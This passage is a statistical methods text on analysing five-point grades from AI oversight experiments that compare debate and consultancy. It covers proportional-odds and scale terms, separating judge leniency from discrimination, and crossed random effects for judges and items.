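The model above uses the same debate coefficient at all four thresholds. With a logit link, this means that debate multiplies the odds of at least a 2, at least a 3, at least a 4 and a 5 by the same number, which is called the proportional-odds assumption. Models with other links make an equivalent assumption on their own scales.

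A protocol could easily violate the proportional-odds assumption. Suppose the critic in a debate can always find some small fault in an excellent answer, so half of the answers that would have got a 5 get a 4, and no other grade changes. The odds of a 5 fall by more than half, while the odds at the three lower cut-points stay the same. Debate could also spread impressions out, the problem that made averages misleading in the previous section. If it raised the average impression by 0.5 and increased the spread by half, it would produce more 5s and more 1s.

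| Effect of debate | Odds ratio, 2 or higher | 3 or higher | 4 or higher | 5 | Single odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises all impressions by 0.5 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| Turns half of the 5s into 4s | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.47 | about 0.94 |
| Raises the average by 0.5 and widens the spread by half | 0.72 | 1.11 | 1.76 | 2.72 | about 1.5 |

The last column shows roughly what the usual model would estimate from a large sample. In the second row, it would estimate almost no effect of debate, even though debate halves the number of top grades.

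Selman, Lee and colleagues (2025) simulated this kind of failure in *Evaluating the performance of Bayesian cumulative logistic models in randomised controlled trials*. In one set of scenarios, treatment changed only the odds of the top category. When the effect was fairly large and the scale had many categories, close to 0% of the proportional-odds model's 95% intervals contained the true effect at that cut-point. Large samples make this worse because the interval narrows around the wrong value. The choice of model mattered less for scales with few categories. Selman and colleagues tested scales with three, seven and eleven categories, so a five-point scale falls between their mildest case and the more serious ones.

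### Checking the assumption

The simplest check of proportional odds is to split the grades at each cut-point in turn, fit an ordinary logistic regression to each split and plot the four odds ratios with their intervals. Selman and colleagues suggest that the assumption may be reasonable if all the estimates favour the same protocol and the intervals overlap.

That test is easy to pass in a small study. If the true odds ratio were 1.65 at every cut-point and each protocol had 120 independent grades, 95% of estimates would fall between about 0.7 and 3.9 at the lowest cut-point and between about 0.8 and 3.4 at the highest. Harrell (2022), in *Assessing the Proportional Odds Assumption and Its Impact*, simulated ten trials of 210 patients with a true odds ratio of 0.3 at every cut-point. In one trial, the estimates ranged from 0.26 to 1.00. With samples this small, neither a jagged plot nor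 overlapping intervals are good evidence about whether the assumption holds.

Formal tests have the same weakness. The Brant test compares the coefficients from the separate regressions, while a likelihood-ratio test checks whether extra coefficients improve the fit by more than chance would. In the wine data, the odds ratios for leaving the grape skins in contact with the juice were 5.0, 4.5, 5.3 and 2.9 at the four cut-points. The likelihood-ratio test gave no evidence that they differed (p = 0.90), but with only 72 ratings it would have detected only large differences.

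It is often more useful to measure how much assuming a constant treatment effect across the scale changes the predicted grades. Harrell did this for a study of 148 patients with a seven-level outcome, merging the rarest levels. Letting the effect vary changed the predicted probabilities by about two percentage points on average. The bootstrap intervals for the changes were wide and included zero, so there was little reason to prefer the more complicated model.

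### What the remedies cost

The most flexible remedy is to give debate a separate coefficient at each threshold. Analysts call these category-specific effects, or partial proportional odds if only some predictors get them. Giving each protocol its own set of thresholds is equivalent. With the three protocols in the invented experiment, this raises the number of protocol coefficients from two to eight.

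The effect at a single cut-point is also harder to estimate. If the odds were proportional in the worked example, estimating debate's effect from one cut-point as precisely as the one-coefficient model does would take about 3.7 times as many grades at the lowest cut-point, 1.6 and 1.3 times as many at the middle two, and 2.5 times as many at the highest. The corresponding figures in Harrell's study range from 1.8 to 10.6. Extreme cut-points need more grades because few grades lie beyond them. For example, only about nine of 120 grades under debate would be 1s.

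When Selman and colleagues applied the flexible model to a COVID-19 trial, it gave implausible odds ratios where categories contained few or no patients. They recommend separate logistic regressions in such cases.

Category-specific effects can produce negative probabilities. Suppose debate lowers the log-odds of a 4 or 5 by 1 but raises the log-odds of a 5 by 1. The probability of a 4 or 5 would then be 0.15 and the probability of a 5 would be 0.27, leaving −0.12 for a 4. A model that contains only the protocols avoids this because it reproduces the observed percentages. A numerical predictor with a different slope at each threshold is riskier, because the thresholds must cross somewhere if the predictor can take any value.

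A scale term is cheaper. It lets the protocols differ in spread by dividing the distance to each threshold by σ (sigma):

P(grade ≤ k) = F((τₖ − η) / σ)

The analyst sets σ to 1 for consultancy and estimates it for the other protocols, which adds one parameter for each. The third row of the table above comes from this formula with σ = 1.5. *Non Proportional Odds Models are Widely Dispensable* (2020) proposes an alternative that adds only one term for each predictor, to describe a tendency towards middle or extreme categories. Such models usually proved flexible enough to replace full sets of category-specific effects.

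Christensen analyses 1,847 ratings of how sure people were that a packet soup sample was the reference product or a test product. Letting the spread differ between the two kinds of product added one parameter and significantly improved the fit (p = 0.001). The estimated spread was 22% wider for the test products. Replacing this scale term with category-specific effects added three more parameters, and the further improvement was just short of significant (p = 0.053).

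The scale term still makes estimates somewhat less precise. In the wine data, letting the spread vary with temperature raised the standard error of the temperature effect from 0.53 to 0.69, equivalent to discarding about 40% of the ratings. That effect was very large. The loss of precision would usually be smaller for an effect of 0.5.

A difference in spread may also be an artefact of the link. When Christensen refitted the soup model with the complementary log-log link, the evidence for unequal spread disappeared (p = 0.54), and the model without a scale term fitted almost as well as the probit model with one. The 1,847 ratings were not enough to tell whether impressions of the test products were more varied or whether all impressions followed a skewed distribution. An analyst who finds a wider spread under debate should refit the model with another link before concluding that debate separates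 good answers from bad.

A scale term makes the log odds ratio rise or fall steadily along the latent scale, so it doesn't fit a protocol that affects only the top grade. The analyst can instead add one coefficient for the top cut-point and keep the protocol's effect equal at the others. In the simulations by Selman and colleagues, this worked well when it matched how they had generated the data, with a bias below 1%. But it is hard to know the pattern beforehand, and choosing the exception after seeing the grades could make a chance fluctuation look like a finding.

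Harrell prefers a compromise, a Bayesian model that allows departures from proportional odds but initially assumes that large ones are unlikely. This assumption matters less as data accumulate. In simulations with 100 people in each group and odds that weren't proportional, the typical error in the log odds ratio at one cut-point was 0.36 when the model assumed proportional odds. Allowing an unrestricted departure reduced the error to 0.31, and using a moderately sceptical starting assumption instead reduced it to 0.30.

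Selman and colleagues, by contrast, found that restricting the departures in this way introduced bias. The two results are compatible because Selman's simulated trials had at least 1,500 participants, enough to estimate separate effects well without the restriction. An oversight experiment with 120 grades per protocol is closer in size to Harrell's simulation, where accepting a little bias can reduce the total error.

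### What a single coefficient still means

If the proportional odds assumption fails, the single odds ratio becomes a kind of average of the odds ratios at the different cut-points. Harrell (2020) argues in *Violation of Proportional Odds is Not Fatal* that it is usually still a reasonable overall comparison. He quotes the statistician Stephen Senn, who doubts that anyone who would accept an analysis at either of two cut-points could object to a compromise between them.

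The coefficient can also be converted into the probability that a random debate grade beats a random consultancy grade, counting ties as half. If OR is the odds ratio, this probability is about OR^0.65 / (1 + OR^0.65), so an odds ratio of 1.65 gives 0.58. With no other predictors, the proportional-odds model is equivalent to the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which depends on the same probability. In Harrell's study of 148 patients, the formula gave 0.603 and direct calculation gave 0.600. The formula also remains accurate over many datasets that violate proportional odds.

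The coefficient is therefore a sound guide to which protocol tends to produce higher grades. Like the average grade, it can put the latent means in the wrong order if the spreads differ, and it doesn't show where on the scale the protocols differ. An organisation that uses a grade of 5 to approve answers for release would want the odds ratio for a 5.

Even then, the separate estimate isn't always better, because it varies more from sample to sample. Harrell calculates how wrong the single odds ratio can be before a separate one becomes more accurate on average. In the example where half of the 5s become 4s, that threshold is a factor of about 1.5 with 120 independent grades per protocol. The single odds ratio of 0.94 is twice the true value of 0.47, so the separate estimate would be more accurate on average.

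In the hypothetical experiment, the researchers can plot the four odds ratios beside the results of the model with a scale term. If the top grade is especially important, they should name the cut-point between it and the next grade down before collecting the data.

### Other ways of arriving at a grade

Cumulative models suit judges who form an overall impression and then place it on a scale. Sequential models assume that an answer must pass each grade to reach the next, and they estimate the probability that it goes beyond the grade it has reached. *Bayesian Ordinal Analysis of Cereal Growth Stage Data from Oat Trials* (2026) uses a sequential model because a plant must go through each stage of growth before the next. A checklist for relevance, then correctness, then completeness would work the same way if a failure at any step ended the grading. Adjacent-category models compare neighbouring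 grades, as if the judge had narrowed the choice to, say, a 3 or a 4. According to *A new specification of generalized linear models for categorical data* (2014), adjacent and cumulative models both suit scales that could run in either direction, whereas sequential models suit processes that cannot run backwards. Adjacent models have no latent-variable interpretation, according to the same paper, but they have the practical advantage that category-specific effects can never produce negative probabilities. The cumulative model is the natural choice for judges who give an answer one overall grade, and an adjacent-category model is a useful alternative if a protocol seems to affect only part of the scale.

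## Separating better judgment from a change in leniency

In a model of raw grades, the protocol coefficient shows whether judges give higher grades under one protocol than under another. If the same answers go through both protocols, a positive coefficient means only that judges became more lenient. It doesn't show whether they also became better or worse at telling good answers from bad.

Small changes in procedure can alter leniency. *Rating the Raters* (2026) found that reversing the order of the questions can make a language model stricter when it rates comments for hate speech. Debate and critique assistance change the procedure much more, and a critique's list of flaws could easily lower every grade.

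The many-facet Rasch model, a relative of the adjacent-category models described above, is an established way to account for leniency. It subtracts a severity term for each rater from the quality of the thing rated. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends it so that a system doesn't outrank another just because its judge was more lenient, and *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits it separately to human and AI ratings of summaries. But in the form both papers use, every rater responds equally strongly to quality, and an oversight experiment needs a model in which the strength of that response can change.

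### Adding the reference grade

Let g be the reference grade minus 3, so that it runs from -2 for the worst answers to 2 for the best. The predictor in the cumulative-link model becomes:

η = shift + (slope + change in slope) × g

The slope describes how strongly judges' impressions rise with the reference grade under consultancy. Every other protocol has its own shift, which measures leniency, and its own change in slope, which measures discrimination. The change in slope is the coefficient of the interaction between protocol and reference grade. The shift and the change in slope are both zero for consultancy.

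Suppose the consultancy slope is 0.8. Protocol A adds 0.5 to every impression and leaves the slope alone. Protocol B raises the slope to 1.2 and has no shift. With the logit link and the thresholds from the earlier worked example (-2, -0.7, 0.7 and 2), the mean grades are:

| Protocol | Reference 1 | Reference 2 | Reference 3 | Reference 4 | Reference 5 | Mean of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
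| Consultancy | 2.01 | 2.48 | 3.00 | 3.52 | 3.99 | 3.00 |
| Protocol A | 2.30 | 2.80 | 3.33 | 3.82 | 4.25 | 3.30 |
| Protocol B | 1.61 | 2.24 | 3.00 | 3.76 | 4.39 | 3.00 |

If 12 of the 60 answers have each reference grade, a test of the main effect alone makes Protocol A look better, although it only made judges more generous. The same test shows no effect for Protocol B, because the lower grades for bad answers cancel out the higher grades for good ones. Under both consultancy and Protocol A, the odds of receiving any given grade or higher are about 5 times as high for an answer with a reference grade of 4 as for one with a reference grade of 2. Under Protocol B, they are about 11 times as high.

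The main effect of Protocol B is zero only because the reference grades are balanced. Suppose instead that 3 answers deserve a 1, 6 deserve a 2, 9 deserve a 3, 21 deserve a 4, and 21 deserve a 5. The mean grade is then 3.43 under consultancy and 3.61 under Protocol B. An analyst who left out the interaction could mistake Protocol B's better discrimination for leniency.

The shift is the difference between protocols when g is zero. Because the reference grade is centred, this is the difference for an answer that deserves a 3. If the analyst entered the reference grades as 1 to 5 instead, Protocol B's shift would be -1.2 and would describe an answer with a reference grade of 0, which is not on the scale. The change in slope would still be 0.4.

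Multiplying a slope by g also treats the reference grades as equally spaced, even though the model does not treat the judges' grades that way. The analyst can check the equal-spacing assumption by giving each reference grade its own coefficient and seeing whether the coefficients rise in a roughly straight line.

### When judgments become less noisy

A protocol could also help judges by making their impressions less erratic, which would lower the scale term σ (the spread of the error). Suppose Protocol C leaves the slope at 0.8 but cuts σ from 1 to two-thirds. Dividing by σ multiplies the slope and all four thresholds by 1.5. Protocol C therefore produces exactly the same distribution of grades as a protocol with the original spread, a slope of 1.2 and thresholds at -3, -1.05, 1.05 and 3. We cannot tell from the data whether the judges' impressions became less noisy or the judges responded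 more strongly to quality while reserving the extreme grades for clearer cases.

The slope divided by the spread is the natural measure of discrimination, and it is 1.2 on either reading. The change in slope alone can be misleading, particularly if the model gives every protocol the same thresholds and spread. The last column below shows approximately what such a model would estimate from a large sample with evenly distributed reference grades.

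| Protocol | Slope | Spread | Slope divided by spread | Estimated change in slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Protocol B: stronger response to quality | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.40 |
| Protocol C: less noise | 0.8 | 0.67 | 1.2 | 0.04 |
| Protocol D: more extreme impressions | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.25 |

The model detects almost none of the improvement under Protocol C. It also estimates a false improvement under Protocol D, where the signal and the noise are both 1.5 times as large, so judges are no better at telling answers apart.

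AI judges could produce the reverse of Protocol D. According to *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026), several studies have found that language models avoid extreme grades and cluster their ratings near the middle of the scale. If a protocol strengthened this tendency, a statistical model with a shared spread would estimate lower discrimination even if the judges ordered the answers just as well.

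The analyst can deal with this by adding a scale term and comparing the ratios of slope to spread, or by keeping the spread at 1 and giving each protocol its own thresholds and slope. In the second version, the slopes are already the ratios, but each protocol after consultancy adds five parameters instead of three.

Signal detection theory also separates leniency, or how readily an observer says yes, from discrimination, or how well the observer tells two kinds of case apart. *Estimating Signal Detection Models with regression using the brms R package* (2017) shows how to fit signal detection models as regressions. The thresholds are the observer's criteria, and discriminability is the distance between the average impressions of the two kinds of case, divided by the spread of those impressions.

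A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of good cases rated above each threshold against the share of bad cases rated above the same threshold. A judge who becomes more lenient moves along the curve, while a more discriminating judge has a higher curve. *A General Regression Methodology for ROC Curve Estimation* (Tosteson and Begg, 1988) estimates these curves from ordinal ratings with two regression equations, one for location and one for scale. In an oversight experiment, the location equation would contain the protocol, the reference grade and their interaction, and the scale equation would contain the protocol.

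The area under the curve is a more intuitive measure. It is the probability that a judge has a more favorable impression of a randomly chosen good answer than of a randomly chosen bad one. For answers with reference grades of 4 and 2, this probability is about 75% under consultancy, Protocol A and Protocol D, and about 84% under Protocols B and C.

### False interactions in linear models

Domingue, Kanopka and colleagues (2022), in *Ubiquitous Bias and False Discovery Due to Model Misspecification*, showed how linear regression can produce an interaction that doesn't exist. Many analysts would use such a regression to test discrimination, with protocol, reference grade and their product as predictors of the grades.

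They simulated data with two unrelated predictors and a true interaction of zero, using 10,000 datasets for each setting and sample sizes from 250 to 1,000. In one set of simulations, the outcome was yes or no, and each predictor had a coefficient of 1 on the logit scale. When the intercept was zero, so that the two outcomes were about equally common, the linear model produced false positives at the proper rate. When the intercept was 2, which gives an average case an 88% probability of "yes", the linear model's estimates of the interaction were strongly biased, and it produced far too many false positives at every sample size. The false positive rate for logistic regression was about 5% in both settings.

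The bias comes from the shape of the logistic curve, which flattens near the top. If one predictor has already made a "yes" very likely, the other can't raise the probability much further. The linear model can only represent this as a negative interaction. The bias doesn't shrink in larger samples, so collecting more data makes a false positive more likely. Robust standard errors don't help, because the estimate itself is wrong.

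Domingue and colleagues found similar problems with counts, scales that have a floor and scales whose units get wider towards one end. They also describe a depression study in which the interaction between genetic risk and trauma was significant in a linear model but not in a logistic one. For scales without equal intervals, they suggest considering an ordinal model. They didn't simulate five-point grades or mixed models, so this suggestion is an inference from related cases. However, Liddell and Kruschke had already shown that averaging ordinal grades can distort interactions.

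Oversight experiments are especially prone to this problem. Domingue and colleagues show algebraically that the leading part of the false interaction is proportional to the product of the two main effects, which here are the effect of the reference grade and the change in leniency. The effect of the reference grade should be large if judges are any good, so any change in leniency can distort the coefficient meant to measure discrimination.

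Suppose the judges are generous and add 1.5 to every impression under both protocols. Under consultancy, the mean grade is 2.93 for answers that deserve a 1 and 4.64 for answers that deserve a 5, a gap of 1.70. Protocol A raises these means to 3.26 and 4.76, and the gap shrinks to 1.50. A linear model would show judges becoming less discriminating under Protocol A, although the latent slope hasn't changed. If the judges were strict by the same amount, the gap would grow from 1.70 to 1.86, and the added leniency would be mistaken for better judgment.

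A real interaction on the latent scale can also vanish or reverse on the grade scale. Suppose a new protocol raises the slope from 0.8 to 1.0 and makes the generous judges more lenient. If their leniency shifts by 0.75, the grade gap between the best and worst answers stays at 1.70. If it shifts by 1, the gap falls to 1.57, because most good answers were already getting a 5 and only the bad ones have much room to rise.

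The right scale depends on the purpose. The latent slope is the better measure of whether judges perceive differences in quality. But if an organisation acts on the grades, a protocol that moves the grades of bad answers closer to those of good ones may do harm even though judges perceive quality better. It therefore makes sense to report both the latent coefficients and the predicted grades for each reference grade.

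The latent interaction also depends on the link, since a different assumption about the latent distribution stretches the scale differently. A crossover, as under Protocol B, is much stronger evidence. Bad answers get lower grades than under consultancy and good answers get higher ones, and no order-preserving renumbering of the grades could undo that. If a protocol raises all grades but raises those of good answers more, the conclusion depends on the scale. A protocol can improve discrimination without a crossover, particularly if it also changes leniency, but then the claim needs more support.

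### Distance from the reference grade

A simpler approach is to analyse the absolute distance between the judge's grade and the reference grade. This needs no interaction term, so it avoids false interactions and the large samples that interactions require. It also penalises a judge who ranks the answers perfectly but marks each one a grade too high, an error that a measure of discrimination ignores. Such errors would matter to an organisation that relies on individual grades.

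In the example with balanced reference grades, distance gives a sensible result. The average distance is 0.96 under consultancy, 0.99 under Protocol A and 0.77 under Protocol B. The results are less reassuring when most answers are good, as in the earlier example with 42 answers that deserve a 4 or a 5:

| Reference grades | Consultancy | Protocol A | Protocol B | Same grade for every answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
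| Evenly spread | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 1.20 (always 3) |
| Mostly high | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.85 (always 4) |

Protocol A now seems to improve accuracy, because leniency usually moves the grade in the right direction when most answers deserve a high one. A judge who gave every answer a 4 without reading it would do even better. A judge can err in only one direction when an answer deserves a 1 or a 5, so the effect of leniency on distance depends heavily on which answers the researchers chose.

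Cronbach (1954), in *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"*, analysed this problem in studies of how well people predict one another's answers to questionnaires. He used squared distance because the algebra is easier. In the simplest case, with one grade per answer, the average squared distance is:

(difference in means)² + s² + t² − 2rst

Here s is the standard deviation of the judge's grades, t is that of the reference grades, and r is the correlation between the two sets of grades. The difference in means reflects leniency, and r reflects discrimination. Separately from both, s also affects the distance.

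Suppose the means are equal, t is 1 and r is 0.4. A judge whose grades vary as much as the reference grades has an average squared distance of 1.2, while a judge who gives the same grade every time has an average squared distance of 1. The lowest value possible with this correlation is 0.84, which requires a spread of 0.4. Cronbach concluded that a judge with some insight who makes extreme distinctions can do worse than one with no insight who makes no distinctions.

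Cronbach's illustrative data include such a case. Eight people interviewed one another and predicted each other's answers to eight questions. One of them was very good at predicting which questions would have higher average answers, with a correlation of 0.92, but still scored poorly because the predicted averages varied too much. Their standard deviation was 0.76, compared with 0.44 for the real averages. Cronbach recommended measuring the components separately.

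Measures of agreement can also mix skill with severity. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), 36.3% of cases in one dataset had reference labels of 4 or 5, but none of the five AI judges gave those grades to more than 4.2% of cases. The judges fell further short of the human benchmark on criteria they graded more harshly, but this relationship disappeared after the researchers shifted the AI grades to correct for the harshness. At least some of the apparent lack of skill was therefore severity, which is much easier to correct.

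Distance also assumes equally spaced grades, as the signed-rank test does. It is useful as a secondary outcome, especially if researchers report it separately for each reference grade and say how often judges erred upwards and downwards.

### A published test with AI explanations

In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) studied a closely related interaction. They tested whether written explanations help a judge evaluate a model that forecasts a household's weekly electricity use. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, wrote the explanations and acted as the judges.

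In the first experiment, judges estimated the size of the error in each of 60 forecasts by choosing one of four ranges, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Some saw only the forecast and the data behind it. Others also saw either performance statistics or numerical measures of how much each input had influenced the forecast, or both. A final group saw all of this and a written explanation. The experiment produced 720 judgments.

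The explanation didn't improve accuracy, which was 41.7% with all the numerical information and 39.2% when judges also had the explanation. Lukassen and colleagues analysed confidence with a cumulative-link mixed model that included an interaction between condition and whether the judge was correct. This interaction has the same form as the one between protocol and reference grade, with confidence replacing the judge's grade as the outcome and correctness replacing the reference grade g.

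| Information given to the judge | Mean confidence when wrong | Mean confidence when right |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast and data only | 3.46 | 3.14 |
| All numerical information | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| All numerical information and explanation | 3.90 | 3.94 |

The paper presents the significant interaction as evidence of overconfidence, but with the usual coding, an interaction measures how much more confidence rises for right answers than for wrong ones. Between the first and last rows, confidence rose by 0.80 when judges were right and by 0.44 when they were wrong. Judges with the least information were more confident when wrong, and with all the information their confidence was almost unrelated to correctness, which is a modest gain in discrimination. The evidence of overconfidence is the rise in confidence for wrong answers, which is a change in leniency. Most of this rise came with the numerical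 information, and the explanation added no significant further increase in confidence (p = 0.62).

Another experiment found that judges' confidence better distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones when they saw an explanation, without a general rise in confidence. Judges predicted how a forecast would respond to changes in its inputs. With an explanation, their mean confidence was 4.13 when they were right and 3.82 when they were wrong, compared with 4.02 and 3.91 without one. The paper reports a significant interaction (p = 0.019), but the corresponding term in a model that predicted correctness from confidence was not significant (p = 0.095).

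Lukassen and colleagues corrupted the inputs to some forecasts and asked judges whether each forecast was reliable. Explanations halved the detection of corrupted forecasts, from 30% to 15%, and slightly raised accuracy on normal ones, from 95% to 98.3%. In a model of correct verdicts, the interaction between explanation and corruption was significant (p = 0.002). But the correct verdict is "reliable" for a normal forecast and "unreliable" for a corrupted one, so greater leniency raises accuracy on the first and lowers it on the second. Explanations multiplied the odds of a "reliable" verdict by about 3.2 for normal forecasts and 3.1 for corrupted ones, with little sign that the judges' discrimination changed. A significant interaction in a model of correctness can therefore reflect a change in leniency.

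Correctness is also a riskier predictor than a reference grade. Experts set the reference grade before the experiment, so it is the same under every protocol. But the protocol may affect whether a judge is correct, so the wrong answers under one protocol may come from different, perhaps harder, cases than those under another.

### Errors in the reference grades

Random errors in the reference grades shrink the estimated slopes. If 80% of the variance in the reference grades reflects real differences in quality, slopes of 0.8 and 1.2 would appear as roughly 0.64 and 0.96, reducing the difference between them from 0.4 to 0.32. When every protocol uses the same answers, random errors mainly make a real improvement harder to detect. Errors that judges and experts share are more serious, because a protocol that leads judges into the experts' mistakes will seem to improve discrimination, while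 one that helps judges avoid those mistakes will seem to reduce it. Using an AI model to produce the reference grades increases this risk for AI judges. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, AI judges agreed with one another more than with the reference labels on all seven ordinal scales. Having several experts grade each answer independently lets researchers estimate the random error, but agreement among the experts cannot reveal a mistake they all make. Where the experts may be wrong, researchers can include answers with deliberately planted flaws, whose presence doesn't depend on anyone's judgment.

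## Modelling judges and items as crossed samples

The 360 grades in the invented experiment are not independent, because each of the 24 judges gives 15 of them and each of the 60 items receives six. Suppose the standard deviation on the latent scale is 1 between judges and 1 between items with the same reference grade, and the remaining error has the standard logistic variance of about 3.3. The 360 grades then estimate how generous judges are overall about as precisely as 78 independent grades would.

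Repeated observations have advantages too. In *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013) give the example of a manufacturer that tests two cat-food recipes over 56 meals. The cats eat an average of 107 grams of one recipe and 93 grams of the other, and a t-test that treats the meals as independent gives p = 0.09. But the meals come from only seven cats, so they are weaker evidence about cats in general than the t-test implies. Having several meals from each cat does, however, make it possible to separate its appetite from its preferences. A large appetite for both recipes doesn't affect the comparison, but an unusual preference does, because another seven cats might have preferred the other recipe.

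Some judges are more lenient than others under every protocol, and some respond more strongly to debate. Items also vary in how highly they are graded overall and in how much debate changes their grades, but researchers took much longer to allow for the differences between items.

### Why items need the same treatment as people

DeBruine and Barr (2021), in *Understanding Mixed-Effects Models Through Data Simulation*, imagine a study of whether people born on even-numbered days look more trustworthy than those born on odd-numbered days. If the study uses ten faces of each kind, one set will look slightly more trustworthy by luck, and a thousand raters would mostly agree about which. A test that treats only the raters as a sample would find a highly significant effect of birthdays. The finding would replicate with new raters and the same faces, but not with new faces.

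The psychologist Herbert Clark made this argument about language research in 1973. Experimenters treated their participants as a sample but their words as fixed, yet drew conclusions about language in general. Clark proposed a cautious test statistic, min-F′, that accounted for variation across both participants and words. Many researchers instead ran one analysis on participant averages and another on word averages, and accepted a result if both were significant.

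Forster and Dickinson's simulations in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* showed that either analysis, used alone, could produce false positives at ten or more times the intended rate in extreme cases. Requiring both to be significant helps, but each still leaves out one source of uncertainty. Barr and colleagues found that this combined rule produces more false positives as samples get larger and as effects vary more between people and items.

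Judd, Westfall and Kenny extended Clark's argument to photographs and other stimuli in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012). They proposed mixed models with random effects for both participants and stimuli, and applied them to well-known datasets. Their 2017 review, *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, cites a meta-analysis of lie-detection research, a task closely related to oversight. The average study had 80 participants but only 12 people for them to judge.

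### The model

Judges and items are crossed when each judge grades many items and each item is graded by many judges. In a nested design, such as pupils within schools, each pupil belongs to only one school. A model with crossed random effects includes separate random terms for judges and items.

To compare debate with consultancy, let x be ½ for debate and −½ for consultancy. For judge j and item i, the predictor in the cumulative-link model becomes:

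η = aⱼ + aᵢ + (β + dⱼ + dᵢ) × x

The average effect of debate is β. The random intercepts aⱼ and aᵢ describe how far the grades given by a judge or received by an item are above or below average under both protocols. The random slopes dⱼ and dᵢ describe how much the effect of debate differs from β for that judge or item. The model assumes these terms follow normal distributions centred on zero and estimates the spread of each distribution, instead of fitting separate parameters for every judge and item.

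In the notation of R, a statistical programming language, the model is:

`grade ~ x + (1 + x | judge) + (1 + x | item)`

The 1 stands for an intercept, the x for a slope, and the name after the bar for the sample over which they vary. Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, use the same structure with a probit link to compare systems that generate text.

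A judge's intercept and slope can be correlated. For example, lenient judges might lower their grades more than other judges when a critic points out flaws, because they had overlooked more of them. With the notation above, the model estimates this correlation.

Coding the protocols as 0 and 1 gives the same β but changes the meaning of the intercepts. The intercept variance then describes differences between judges under consultancy alone, as Judd and colleagues warn. They also warn against fitting a nested model to crossed data, a mistake they have seen in published work. In R, `(1 | judge/item)` would treat A07 as a different item for each judge who graded it, so the model would not account for what those six grades have in common. The same thing happens if the data file numbers each judge's items from 1 to 15.

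Testing discrimination requires the reference grade g as well:

`grade ~ x * g + (1 + x * g | judge) + (1 + x | item)`

Judges can now differ in how strongly they respond to quality and in how strongly debate changes that response. Items have no slope for g because each has only one reference grade.

### What the variances mean

| Source of variation | Meaning in the invented experiment | Effect on the comparison of protocols |
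|---|---|---|
| Judge intercept | Some judges are more lenient under every protocol | Largely cancels |
| Item intercept | Some answers look better or worse than their reference grade implies | Largely cancels |
| Judge slope | Debate raises some judges' grades more than others' | Remains |
| Item slope | Debate raises some answers' grades more than others' | Remains |
| Judge-by-item | A judge reacts unusually to one answer, perhaps because of expertise in its subject | Remains, as part of the residual |
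| Residual | Mood, attention and other passing influences | Remains |

The variance of the item slope may be the most interesting one for oversight. A critic might expose an arithmetic slip clearly but not help judges notice that an answer omits an important consideration. Debate would then help with some answers and not with others, and its average effect would depend on the mix of answers in the study.

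Taylor, Rousselet and colleagues (2022) write in *Rating norms should be calculated from cumulative link mixed effects models* that researchers usually include random effects only to estimate the average effect better, and seldom examine them closely. The fitted model also gives an estimate for each item, which can show which items a protocol worked on. The model pulls extreme estimates towards the average, because an extreme result from a few grades is probably partly luck. With only two grades per protocol for each item, this pull would be strong.

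The intercepts cancel because every judge uses every protocol. Judge j's average impression includes aⱼ + ½(β + dⱼ) under debate and aⱼ − ½(β + dⱼ) under consultancy. The difference is β + dⱼ, which removes the judge's leniency, aⱼ, but keeps the judge's particular response to debate, dⱼ. The same holds for items, since each has two grades under each protocol. In real data the cancellation is only approximate, because the model estimates impressions from grades, some of which may be missing.

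The intercepts still belong in the model. Without them, differences between judges and between items add to the unexplained spread, which sets the unit of the latent scale. With intercept standard deviations of 1 for both judges and items, a debate effect of 0.5 would shrink to about 0.4.

Leaving out the slopes is more dangerous. Barr and colleagues argue that a hypothesis-testing study should include every random slope the design allows, because models with only random intercepts can produce far too many false positives. Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015), in *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models*, point out that including them all reduces power. In an oversight experiment, the judge and item slopes for the coefficient under test should stay in the model unless there is strong evidence that they are negligible. Judd and colleagues also generally prefer the full model,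 but if the software fails to converge, they would drop higher-order interactions that are unlikely to matter.

### Why more grades from the same judges stop helping

When every judge and item meets both protocols equally often, the variance of the estimated difference is approximately:

2σ²/n + (judge-slope variance)/J + (item-slope variance)/I

Here σ² is the residual variance, n is the number of grades under each protocol, J is the number of judges and I is the number of items. Judd and colleagues give this formula for a counterbalanced design; it is rewritten for the coding used here. They code conditions as −1 and 1, which halves every slope, so their version has an extra factor of four.

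Suppose the debate effect is 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 between judges and 0.6 between items. About one judge in six would then give lower grades under debate than under consultancy. In the invented experiment, n is 120, so the residual part of the estimate's variance is 2 × 3.29/120, or 0.055. The judge part is 0.25/24, or 0.010, and the item part is 0.36/60, or 0.006. The total is 0.071, so the standard error is √0.071, or 0.27.

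An estimate of 0.5 would then have a p-value of about 0.06. Without the slopes, the standard error would be about 0.23 and the p-value about 0.03. Two analysts could therefore disagree about whether debate had a significant effect because only one let the effect vary between judges and items.

| Judges | Items | Grades per protocol | Residual part | Judge part | Item part | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
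| 24 | 60 | 120 | 0.055 | 0.010 | 0.006 | 0.27 |
| 24 | 60 | 480 | 0.014 | 0.010 | 0.006 | 0.17 |
| 24 | 60 | Unlimited | 0 | 0.010 | 0.006 | 0.13 |
| 96 | 60 | 480 | 0.014 | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.15 |
| 96 | 240 | 480 | 0.014 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.13 |

Extra grades from the same judges on the same items reduce only the residual part. In the second row, every judge grades all 60 items, the most possible without grading an item twice. Quadrupling the grades, judges and items together halves the standard error (last row), but quadrupling the grades alone does not. With only four judges, the judge part would be 0.063, and no number of grades or items could bring the standard error below 0.25.

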